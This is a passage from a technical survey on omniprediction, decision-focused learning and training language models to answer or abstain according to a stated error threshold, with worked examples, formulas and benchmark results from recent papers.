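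Once the forecasts are calibrated, the condition on the right reduces to multiaccuracy for threshold users and yes-or-no rules. This means that the forecasts for the patients a rule selects must add up to the number of those patients who are sick. The model with U fails because V clears 100 of every 1,000 patients, and U's forecasts for those 100 add up to 40 cases, although none of them is sick.

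Multiaccuracy is easier to achieve than multicalibration, which would require the count to be right at each forecast value separately. Under multiaccuracy, the forecasts can predict five cases too many among selected patients with a forecast of 0.2 and five too few among those with a forecast of 0.6, because the two errors cancel in the total.

If every benchmark rule outputs yes or no, calibration plus multiaccuracy is enough for any bounded loss, convex or not. For rules that output a score, the necessary checks depend on the family of losses. The losses behind linear and logistic regression need only multiaccuracy against the scores themselves. Other losses that change gradually with the action need a check for each narrow range of scores, which can require a much harder search.

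### Omniprediction at the price of one loss

Minimizing a single known loss to within $\varepsilon$ of the best rule takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ past cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the benchmark class. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that the 2023 paper's algorithm needs a number of cases that grows like $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, and reduces this to about $d/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ now measures the complexity of the benchmark rules combined with the losses. For many families of losses, serving every user therefore requires hardly more data than serving one.

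The saving comes from weakening the calibration requirement. A threshold user's action depends only on whether the forecast is above the threshold. Okoroafor and colleagues therefore require the forecasts on each side of every threshold to be right on average, instead of checking every forecast value. They call this proper calibration and prove that it gives every user the left-hand approximation above.

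Their basic algorithm processes one past case per round and keeps a weight for each threshold check and each multiaccuracy check, which rises as errors on that check accumulate. For the next case, the algorithm adds up the weighted checks at each possible forecast. The sign of the total determines which outcome would make the accumulated errors worse. The algorithm finds two neighbouring forecasts with opposite signs and chooses between them at random, so that the possible errors nearly cancel whichever outcome occurs. For a new patient, the final predictor picks one of the forecasting functions from these rounds at random.

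This has two drawbacks. Two identical patients can receive different forecasts, and the algorithm has to track every benchmark rule, which is impractical for a large class. Okoroafor and colleagues give a faster version that only needs a procedure for finding the best rule on a dataset, but the number of cases it needs grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$.

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) removes the need for a randomized predictor when users best-respond to forecasts. Every proper score is a weighted sum of the losses of users who act when the forecast passes a given threshold, so the predictor only has to do well at each threshold. The method fits the best benchmark rule for each of many thresholds and then merges the rules into one predictor.

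The two hospitals illustrate a merge. The cream hospital's best single-test rule places each patient's probability above or below 0.1, and the surgical hospital's rule places it above or below 0.5.

| Patients | Share | Cream hospital's rule | Surgical hospital's rule | Merged forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk on U, cleared by V | 5% | Below 0.1 | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Low risk on U, not cleared | 45% | Above 0.1 | Below 0.5 | Between 0.1 and 0.5 |
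| High risk on U, not cleared | 45% | Above 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| High risk on U, cleared by V | 5% | Below 0.1 | Above 0.5 | Rules conflict |

The rules contradict each other only for the patients in the last row. The method resolves this by checking how many such patients were sick in the past. None were, so their forecast is below 0.1. The cream hospital still loses 0.05 per patient, and the surgical hospital's loss falls from 0.15 to 0.125 because it no longer operates on these patients.

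With more thresholds, the method merges neighbouring rules in pairs, then merges the results, and so on. For 10,000 past cases, Gibbs and Tibshirani's formula, ignoring constants, gives 64 thresholds, and so six rounds of merging. The number of cases needed again grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$.

They also prove that calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines calibration and multiaccuracy, needs more data than omniprediction when calibration is measured by expected calibration error. Developers can verify a forecast value only if many cases share it, so they need to use few values, but multiaccuracy may require finer distinctions between cases. Because of this conflict, the error can't shrink faster than $n^{-2/5}$ with $n$ cases. Multicalibration is at least as hard, so a company that trains for it to get an omnipredictor uses more data than necessary.

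### Fixed forecasts and subgroups

*Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) extends fixed forecasts to broader families of losses and to multicalibration. It gives a small example of why one can't simply draw the random forecasts once and keep them. Suppose half of all patients have a type of lesion that is never cancer, and the other half have a type that always is. A predictor gives the harmless type a forecast of $1/3$ with probability $2/3$, and otherwise a forecast of $2/3$. It does the reverse for the cancerous type. A third of the patients with a forecast of $1/3$ have cancer, as do two thirds of those with a forecast of $2/3$, so the predictor is calibrated. But if we draw one forecast for each type and keep it, the expected calibration error is at least $1/6$.

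The problem arises only when identical cases are common. If every patient is different, the random errors average out across patients, so fixing the forecasts in advance is harmless. If a type of patient is very common, developers can estimate its disease rate directly. Between these extremes, a type can be too common to safely fix its forecast at random but too rare for developers to estimate its rate precisely. Noarov and Roth's algorithm therefore calculates a confidence interval for each type that appears repeatedly in the data and allows only forecasts near this interval. More common types have narrower intervals, which leave less randomness to remove.

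Their result also covers panprediction, which requires a predictor to compete with the benchmark class for every loss within every subgroup on a list. A company could use panprediction to protect older patients from a model that works well only on average. Multicalibration gives a similar guarantee if the checks include each combination of a subgroup and a rule, but Gopalan and colleagues' bound is weaker for smaller subgroups. For actions between 0 and 1, the bound is 40 times as large for a subgroup with 5% of the patients as for all patients. Noarov and Roth report that Balakrishnan and colleagues, who introduced panprediction, needed about $1/\varepsilon^3$ cases for fixed forecasts and $1/\varepsilon^2$ for randomized ones. The new algorithm needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ for fixed forecasts.

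The table compares these results, leaving out constants, logarithms and the complexity of the benchmark class.

| Goal | Cases for an error of $\varepsilon$ | At $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Result from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss for one known user | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | Classical theory |
| Omniprediction, random forecasts | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | Okoroafor and colleagues |
| The same, with the faster algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 100 million | Okoroafor and colleagues |
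| Omniprediction, fixed forecasts, proper scores | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | Gibbs and Tibshirani |
| Omniprediction, fixed forecasts, broader losses | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | Noarov and Roth |
| Panprediction, fixed forecasts | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 10,000 | Noarov and Roth |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy | Between $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 100,000 to 1 million | Gibbs and Tibshirani |
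| Multicalibration, fixed forecasts | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 million | Noarov and Roth |

A complex benchmark class can make these figures much larger. For cut-off rules on a weighted sum of ten features, $d$ is 11, so a figure of 10,000 cases rises to about 110,000.

*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) studies how simple an omnipredictor can be. It considers predictors built from a limited number of weighted sums of the features, a limit that the algorithms in the table do not have.

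### An omnipredictor can be badly calibrated

The higher requirements in the table raise the question of whether omniprediction needs any form of calibration. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that it does not. The proof uses the fact that moving a forecast towards the true probability never raises the expected loss of a user who best-responds to it. So moving an omnipredictor's forecasts towards the true probabilities, each by any amount that doesn't overshoot, gives another omnipredictor.

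In the coin example, a constant forecast of 0.5 is an omnipredictor for convex losses against weighted sums of the coins. A predictor that correctly forecasts 1 when the number of heads is even, but still forecasts 0.5 when it is odd, is also an omnipredictor. However, its average forecast is 0.75 for an event that happens half the time. A user with a threshold of 0.5 makes no mistakes with these forecasts but, based on them, expects to lose 0.125 per toss.

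An omnipredictor therefore helps users choose good actions but need not accurately estimate the loss from those actions. A hospital that never learns the true diagnoses might want both, which requires a stronger property called loss outcome indistinguishability. Casacuberta and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this property does require a form of calibration and multiaccuracy.

Okoroafor and colleagues also show that the slower rate Gibbs and Tibshirani found for calibrated multiaccuracy depends on using expected calibration error. With proper calibration instead, the Okoroafor algorithm achieves both calibration and multiaccuracy at the optimal rate.

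### Several outcomes and numerical outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the known guarantees require much more data. In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) give an algorithm that allows infinite benchmark classes and needs about $1/\varepsilon^{k+1}$ cases for $k$ outcomes. For the seven categories of skin lesion in HAM10000, an error of 0.1 would require around 100 million cases, ignoring constants. Nobody has shown that this many cases are necessary. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) addresses computing time instead. It gives a multiclass method for sequences of forecasts that runs efficiently whenever the underlying rules have an efficient online learning algorithm.

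For numerical outcomes, Gopalan and colleagues divide the range into narrow intervals and treat each interval as a class. Their limit on the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of classes, and a forecast of ice-cream sales from 0 to 100 tubs in steps of five would have 20 classes. The problem is much easier if all users need the same summary, such as the mean or a particular quantile. The consistent scores for these summaries are weighted sums of elementary scores, so Gibbs and Tibshirani's method for yes-or-no events also applies to them. Stock-keepers with the same cost ratio need the same quantile, and the method would give them one forecast that competes with the benchmark class on every score consistent for that quantile.

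### A guarantee is only as good as its benchmark

A predictor can meet the definition and still be useless. If the benchmark class contains only constant actions, forecasting the base rate for everyone is enough. In the coin example, the class includes every weighted sum of the coins, but always forecasting 0.5 still meets the definition for convex losses. Someone who knew to check whether the number of heads was even could predict every outcome correctly.

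A larger class makes the guarantee more useful but harder to achieve. Gibbs and Tibshirani show that if the class contains every possible rule, omniprediction is essentially as hard as estimating the true probabilities. For smooth probabilities that depend on $k$ features, the average error from $n$ examples then shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(k+2)}$. With ten features, halving this bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

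Defenders can reply that ordinary training is also limited by its model family, and that an omnipredictor at least guarantees each user a result close to the best in the class. Developers can also choose a class that contains the rules their customers already use, so that no customer would lose much by switching.

That reply is less convincing for users with very low thresholds. They lose little by always acting, but the error $\delta$ is the same for them as for everyone else. At a threshold of 0.01, an error of 0.01 makes the guarantee useless, and reducing the error to 0.001 takes 100 times as many cases. The theory also assumes a procedure that reliably finds either the best rule in the class or a violation, and no such procedure is known for large neural networks.

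### Tests on data

Experiments with these algorithms are still few and small. Gibbs and Tibshirani compared a version of the calibrated multiaccuracy algorithm from 2023, their simplified version of the randomized algorithm, and their merging method. They measured the largest gap, over all thresholds tested, between a user's loss with the combined predictor and the loss with the benchmark rule fitted for that threshold.

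In simulations with linear rules and a single feature, calibrated multiaccuracy had the largest gap at every sample size. The randomized method did better than merging when there was little data, and the two were almost equal when there was more. The randomized method depended on a well-chosen learning rate, while merging worked best with its only tuning parameter set to zero.

The other test used real forecasts from a competition to predict sales at ten Walmart stores. The benchmark class was 43 competitors' forecasts of whether a store would sell at least one unit of a product on a given day. Gibbs and Tibshirani chose the best competitor for each threshold from 500 product-store pairs on one day, combined the chosen forecasts using data from a week later, and tested the result on the following week's data. Calibrated multiaccuracy again did worst, with a larger gap than even the best single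 competitor. With 16 thresholds, the randomized method had a gap of almost zero after only 25 training cases, probably because it starts from a sensible average of the available forecasts. The merging method needed more data to reach a similar gap.

These results support the theory's ranking of the methods, although the main comparisons show each method with its most favourable setting. They also suggest that the theoretical requirements are stricter than necessary, because reusing the same data worked well even though the proofs for merging require fresh data in every round. The comparison did not include a flexible model trained on the log score with all 43 forecasts as inputs, so it can't show whether a company needs a special algorithm to get these benefits.

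## Learn the user's loss and train for it

The approaches so far treat users' losses as unknown, but a company can sometimes ask users what their losses are. If the cream hospital were its only customer, the company could learn that the threshold is 0.1 and build in test V, although U does better on both standard scores. A simple model will always be wrong somewhere, so developers who know the loss can try to put the errors where they don't change any decisions. Decision-focused learning does this by training a model on the loss from the decisions it leads to, instead of on the size of its forecast errors.

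### A worse forecast that picks the better route

*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) explains the idea with a driver who can take a ring road, which always takes 30 minutes, or go through town, which takes 20 minutes in light traffic, 25 in medium and 60 in heavy. The three traffic levels are equally common and equally spaced, and the model can only fit a straight line to the travel times through town.

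| Time through town, in minutes | Light | Medium | Heavy | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 20 | 25 | 60 | |
| Line with the smallest squared error | 15 | 35 | 55 | 150 |
| Another line | 9 | 27 | 45 | 350 |

A driver who uses the first line takes the ring road in medium traffic and wastes 5 minutes. A driver who uses the second line always takes the faster road, although the second line's squared error is more than twice as large. The second line underestimates the delay in heavy traffic by 15 minutes, but this doesn't matter because the driver would avoid the town anyway.

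### Training on regret

In a larger network, let $c$ be the list of actual travel times on every road and $\hat c$ the forecast. A route $w$ has a 1 for each road it uses and a 0 for the others, so its total time is $c^\top w$. Let $w^*(c)$ be the fastest route for the times $c$. Regret here compares the chosen route with the fastest one in hindsight:

$$R(\hat c,c)=c^\top w^*(\hat c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

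Developers usually train a model by following the slope of its score, but the slope of regret is zero almost everywhere. If the first line's forecast for medium traffic fell from 35 minutes to 34, the driver would still take the ring road and waste 5 minutes. Regret drops to zero only when the forecast falls below 30, so at 35 the slope doesn't show whether to raise or lower the forecast.

Elmachtoub and Grigas replace regret with an upper limit on it, called SPO+, which does have a useful slope:

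$$\max_w\,(c-2\hat c)^\top w+2\hat c^\top w^*(c)-c^\top w^*(c).$$

For two roads, this simplifies to $\max(0,\,d-2g)$, where $d$ is the time the faster road actually saves and $g$ is the saving the model forecasts for that road. In medium traffic $d=5$, and the first line has $g=30-35=-5$, so the penalty is 15. Each minute cut from the town forecast lowers the penalty by 2, until the penalty reaches zero at a forecast of 27.5. The second line has no penalty at any traffic level.

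In a larger network, each training step finds the fastest route for the times $2\hat c-c$ and compares it with the route that was actually fastest. It then lowers the forecasts for roads that are only on the actual fastest route and raises them for roads that are only on the other route.

SPO+ is convex in the forecast, which makes it much easier to minimize than regret. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that minimizing SPO+ with unlimited data and an unrestricted model gives the true average costs if the costs vary continuously and symmetrically around their averages and a single decision is best on average. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, bound how much regret can remain when SPO+ is close to its minimum.

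But travel times are often not symmetric. Suppose the town road is 5 minutes faster than the ring road on 90% of days and 100 minutes slower on the rest, with no warning. The ring road is 5.5 minutes faster on average, and a model trained on squared error would learn this. But the expected SPO+ penalty is 23.3 for that correct forecast and only 10.5 for a forecast that the town road saves 2.5 minutes. A model trained on SPO+ would therefore recommend the town road.

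Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) use a different method, called PEAR, in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*. They add a small curved term to the decision problem so that decisions change gradually with the forecast. They prove that, under standard conditions, the slope of regret is then the forecast error with the parts that can't affect the decision removed. For example, an investor whose portfolio shares must add up to 100% makes the same choice if every forecast return is too high by the same amount, so training ignores that error.

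### When estimating first does better

Training on the decision can waste information, so it may not lead to better decisions. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) shows this with a choice between two actions whose losses are $Y$ and $-Y$. A known feature $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and for each $x$ the average of $Y$ is $x$, so the first action is better when $x$ is negative. The model has the correct form, $x-\theta$, but has to estimate $\theta$, whose true value is 0. A nonzero $\theta$ leads to the wrong action only when $x$ lies between 0 and $\theta$, and the average regret against the best rule is $\theta^2/2$.

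Least squares estimates $\theta$ from the average difference between $x$ and $Y$. With $n$ cases and a noise variance of 1, its expected regret is $1/(2n)$. Integrated training picks the $\theta$ whose decisions would have had the lowest total loss on past cases. In simulations, its regret shrank at a rate of about $n^{-2/3}$, so eight times as much data reduced it to a quarter, compared with an eighth for least squares. All values of $\theta$ between two neighbouring past cases lead to the same decisions on past cases, so integrated training can't distinguish between them.

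Hu and colleagues prove similar results for linear costs in general. Their bounds for the two methods shrink at the same rate, $n^{-1/2}$, if near-ties between decisions can be arbitrarily common. If near-ties are rarer, both bounds shrink faster, especially the one for estimating first.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, extend the comparison to smooth, nonlinear costs. If the model family contains the true distribution, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With enough data, estimating first still does better, in that its regret is no more likely than the other method's to exceed any given amount. This is because maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to training on the log score, gives the most precise estimates in large samples, and more precise estimates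 lead to lower regret.

The order reverses if the model is misspecified. Least squares will keep fitting the line that wastes 5 minutes in medium traffic, however much data the driver's model receives, while integrated training aims for the line with the lowest loss for the driver. Elmachtoub and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments on stock-keeping and investment, with similar trends in smaller samples.

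Since real models are rarely exactly right, this seems to favour integrated training, but developers can also use a more flexible model. Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid of 40 roads. SPO+ did better with a linear model that had the wrong form, while least squares did better with a model of the correct form and with a flexible model that could only approximate the truth. In similar simulations by Elmachtoub and Grigas, though, a flexible random forest needed 5,000 training cases to match a linear model trained with SPO+. With 100 or 1,000 cases, the linear model did better when the true relationship was strongly curved. Integrated training is therefore most useful when developers have too little data for a flexible model, or need a simple one that people can understand.

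### Benchmark results

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated shortest-path problems and on knapsack problems, where the user picks the most valuable items that fit a capacity limit. The models were linear but the true costs and values were polynomials, so the models were more misspecified at higher degrees. They also used real data on building investments. The table gives regret as a percentage of the best achievable total.

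| Problem | Squared error | SPO+ | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, degree 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 15.4 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Knapsack, degree 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Knapsack, degree 8 | 2.29 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Building investments | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.51 |

The gains are large when the model is badly misspecified and tiny when it is nearly right. The building result is less certain, because each method's regret had a standard deviation of more than 0.5 points over five runs. In a test on US stocks, PEAR returned 59% a year compared with 38% for squared error, but its standard deviation over five runs was 19 points.

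Decision-focused training also takes longer, because it repeatedly solves the decision problem. On the shortest-path problems, training with squared error took less than 10 seconds, while training with SPO+ took more than 40. On the knapsack problems, SPO+ always reached the ten-minute limit.

Developers can also train a model on both forecast error and decision loss. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) uses the gradients of both and reports lower regret than competing methods in four of five settings.

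### When another user adopts the model

Suppose a second driver uses the same model, but their only alternative to the town road takes 50 minutes. In heavy traffic, the line that suited the first driver forecasts 45 minutes through town, so the second driver takes that road. The trip takes 60 minutes, 10 more than the alternative. The least-squares line forecasts 55 minutes, and with it the second driver would have chosen the faster road at every level of traffic.

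Lee and colleagues tested this kind of reuse by training models for one journey across the grid, then using them for a journey between the other two corners. At degree 8, regret rose from 4.4% to 43.4% for SPO+ and from 4.2% to 21.4% for PEAR. Regret for squared error was 14.0%, about the same as before. Even at degree 2, where all the methods had done well on the original journey, regret rose to 9.4% for SPO+ but stayed at 0.14% for squared error.

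Some changes did less damage. At degree 8, when the knapsack's capacity fell from 50% to 30% of the items' total weight, SPO+ still had less than half the regret of squared error (1.98% against 4.25%). When the capacity rose to 90%, SPO+ did slightly worse than squared error (3.07% against 2.73%), but PEAR was still better than both, at 1.23%. These tests changed the available options rather than how users value the outcomes, but they are still relevant to users with different losses because either change can make the decision sensitive to errors that training ignored.

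### Training for several losses

A company that knows both drivers can train on the sum of their regrets. A line that forecasts 4, 28 and 52 minutes sends both drivers the right way at every level of traffic. Tang and Khalil (2022), in *Multi-Task Predict-then-Optimize*, train neural networks this way for several decision problems at once. If all the problems depend on the same costs, the network makes one shared forecast. Otherwise, the problems share the network's early layers but have separate outputs. They found that this gave good compromises between the problems, particularly when there were many of them and little data. Adding up the losses still means choosing how much each user counts, as with weighted scores.

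But the combined model may not suit a new user. A third driver with a 12-minute alternative would see the 4-minute forecast in light traffic, take the town road and lose 8 minutes. With the least-squares line, this driver would have chosen the right road too. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) notes that developers still can't train such models to generalize to new problems.

A model can also take the loss as an input. Loss conditional training, which Dosovitskiy and Djolonga introduced in 2020, draws the parameters of a loss at random for each training case, gives them to the network along with the case, and scores the output with that loss. *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (2024) and *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) both apply the method to data in which one class is rare. The second paper uses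 it to approximate the best results of several models, each trained for one loss.

For threshold users, the parameter could be the threshold $c$. In the earlier example, the true probability was $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, and no single linear model had the right boundary for two thresholds. A model that also receives $c$ can use the score $(1-c)x_1-cx_2$, which is positive exactly when the user should act. Developers can also put the user's threshold in a language model's prompt.

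The user must then state their loss each time, and that loss has to resemble the ones drawn in training. The model's answers for different losses can also contradict each other. Unless developers prevent it, the model might recommend treating a patient at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.1, even though any probability above 0.5 is also above 0.1.

### Losses that users cannot state or that change

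Learning a single threshold can be quick. We can ask a doctor whether they would treat a patient whose risk is 50%, then 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range in which the threshold could lie, so five consistent answers narrow it to about 3 percentage points. But a clinic choosing between four treatments for seven diseases has 28 losses, one for each pair of treatment and disease. Its decisions don't change if we add the same amount to every treatment's loss for one disease, or multiply all the losses by the same positive number, but that still leaves 20 numbers to learn.

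*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) simplifies the task by assuming that a user's objective is a weighted average of a few known goals. For a delivery company, these might be time, fuel and overtime. The method learns the weights by asking the user which solutions they prefer. It picks the solutions to compare from a prepared set, using the disagreement between several estimates of the weights to judge what is still uncertain. This reduces the number of questions, but every new user still has to answer some.

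Someone who receives a probability forecast also needs to know their own loss to act on it, but they can change that loss later without needing a new model. A model trained for a hospital with a threshold of 0.1 may need retraining if a new treatment moves the threshold to 0.3.

*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche et al., 2025) adapts training to objectives and data that change over time. It smooths the objective to give it a usable gradient and adds random perturbations because the objective isn't convex. The paper proves the first regret bounds for this setting, and its two algorithms beat two standard methods in a knapsack experiment. However, they track one changing objective, and the company's customers have different objectives at the same time.

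Training a model for each user's loss also takes staff time. In *Contextual Decision Making*, Hong, Huang and Li (2026) compare learning the expected cost of each decision with learning the full distribution of outcomes. They point out that the distribution can be easier to learn, even though it contains more information, because it may change smoothly with the inputs while a firm's costs jump at thresholds set by its operating rules. They recommend learning the objective directly for a stable, specialized task. But if several departments use the same forecasts for different decisions, adapting a model to each decision takes a lot of coordination, so a shared model of the distribution may be worth building even if it does no better on any single task.

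## Language models: state the user's threshold, or ask for a probability?

A language model can take a user's loss as input more easily than most models, because the user can write it in the prompt. Suppose a quiz player and a pharmacist ask the same model factual questions. A wrong answer is no worse than a blank for the quiz player, but for the pharmacist a wrong answer about a dose is much worse than having to look the dose up. If the model's answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the quiz player wants to see it, but the pharmacist would rather read "I don't know".

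To serve both users with one model, developers can train it to read a threshold in the prompt and answer only when its probability of being correct exceeds that threshold. Alternatively, they can train it to attach a probability to every answer, and each user can compare that probability with their own threshold.

### A scoring rule that states its penalty

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, recommend telling a model how its answers will score. They first proposed this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), with a threshold $t$ written into each question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and an error scores $-t/(1-t)$. If the model's answer is correct with probability $q$, answering has an expected score of

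$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{q-t}{1-t}.$$

Answering has a positive expected score exactly when the probability of being correct, $q$, exceeds the threshold $t$. A wrong answer loses 1 point at $t=0.5$, 3 at $t=0.75$ and 9 at $t=0.9$. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected score of 0.7 at the quiz player's threshold of 0 and −2 at a pharmacist's threshold of 0.9.

Multiplying all three scores by $1-t$ turns this into the threshold user with $c=t$. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer then gains $1-t$ and an error loses $t$.

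Exams have long used such penalties, but most evaluations of language models do not. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. The others in effect set $t=0$, so a guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining. A hidden penalty would not be enough, because a model that is best for one penalty is generally not best for another. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can be best for all of them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a model behaviourally calibrated if, at every threshold $t$, it answers when the probability that its answer is correct exceeds $t$ and otherwise abstains.

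Users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so they get whatever behaviour the developer chose. Released models differ widely in how often they abstain. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but also gets slightly fewer answers right. The quiz player is therefore slightly better off with o4-mini, and the pharmacist is better off with GPT-5-mini.

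### Do models obey a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, this time with the scoring rule in the prompt. All four abstained more at higher thresholds, and stating the rule helped. With an error penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

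Stating the grading rule also changes which improvements look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, because the model abstained on some questions it would have guessed correctly. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the same method raised its score from 0.18 to 0.30.

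Smaller open models respond much less to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. The prompt's wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. At $t=0.75$, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with that line in the prompt and by 5.5 points without it.

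A model that declines a question at a low threshold but answers it at a higher one breaks the rule, unless its estimate of its chance of being right has changed. Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one version.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.037. Some versions also relied on their own estimate of whether the answer was correct, so the test doesn't completely separate poor self-knowledge from failure to follow the threshold.

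### Training a model to follow the threshold

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train this behaviour into Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In what they call explicit risk thresholding, they drew $t$ at random between 0 and 1 for each mathematics problem, stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and used the resulting score as the reward. The trained model abstained more than before, but about equally often at every threshold. It refused too many questions at $t=0$, where it should always answer, and still made errors at $t=1$. Wu and colleagues blamed the noise that random thresholds add to training.

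He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To decide how strongly to adjust each response, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group are wrong and half are "I don't know":

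| Threshold | Reward for an error | Reward for abstaining | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.11 | 0 | −0.056 and 0.056 | −1 and 1 |
| 0.9 | −9 | 0 | −4.5 and 4.5 | −1 and 1 |

The division removes the difference between the two thresholds in every group with exactly two different rewards. A group whose rewards are all equal gives no training signal. Only groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions can carry information about the size of the penalty, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

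Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division, but then groups at $t=0.9$ in the example affect training 81 times as strongly as those at $t=0.1$, and the penalty grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$, a positive number, which doesn't change when answering is the better choice. They raise $b$ steadily from 0 to 1 during training, which shrinks the penalty at $t=0.9$ from 9 to 0.9.

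The schedule for $b$ matters. With $b=0$ throughout, abstention rates fluctuated sharply. With $b=1$ throughout, the model again behaved almost the same at every threshold, probably because a correct answer then always earns exactly 1 more than an error, so a group without abstentions contains no information about $t$.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, independently ran into this difficulty. They trained Qwen3-14B with rewards equivalent to $b=1$, also without dividing by the standard deviation. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of trivia questions the model answered fell by only about 2 percentage points. It fell by as much in a control model whose reward ignored the stated threshold. Each training run used only 504 questions, so a longer run might have done better.

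RLEC makes a model respond to the stated threshold. He et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. When told always to answer, the model was about as accurate as one trained only to be correct. On competition mathematics, it also responded to thresholds in steps of 0.01, and the number of errors fell much faster than the number of correct answers as the threshold rose.

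However, 81% is below the requested 90%, and results on obscure facts were much worse than the average. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model was right about 5% of the time when it had to answer. When it could abstain, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 0.38 below the threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9. A model that never abstained would have been about 0.41 below. The model had learned to answer less often, but not which of its answers to trust. The extra abstentions halved users' average loss compared with ordinary training, but users would have lost nothing if the model had never answered.

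A model trained more simply can also seem to follow the stated threshold when it is only reacting to the prompt's wording. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in its training examples, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 90%.

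### Averaging the rule over all thresholds

After their first attempt failed, Wu and colleagues removed the threshold from the prompt. The model now gives an answer and a probability $p$ that it is correct, and a user with threshold $t$ accepts the answer if $p\ge t$. Wu and colleagues average over all possible users to get a single reward.

They first rescale the rule so that each user's rewards run from −1 to 1. A correct answer earns 1, an error earns −1 and abstaining earns $2t-1$. This is the original rule multiplied by $2(1-t)$, with $2t-1$ added, so answering still pays exactly when $q>t$. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, users with thresholds up to $p$ accept the answer and the rest reject it. The average reward for a correct answer is

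$$\int_0^p 1\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=2p-p^2=1-(1-p)^2,$$

and for an error it is

$$-\int_0^p 1\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=-p^2.$$

Writing $\text{valid}(y)=1$ for a correct answer $y$ and 0 for an error, both cases fit one formula:

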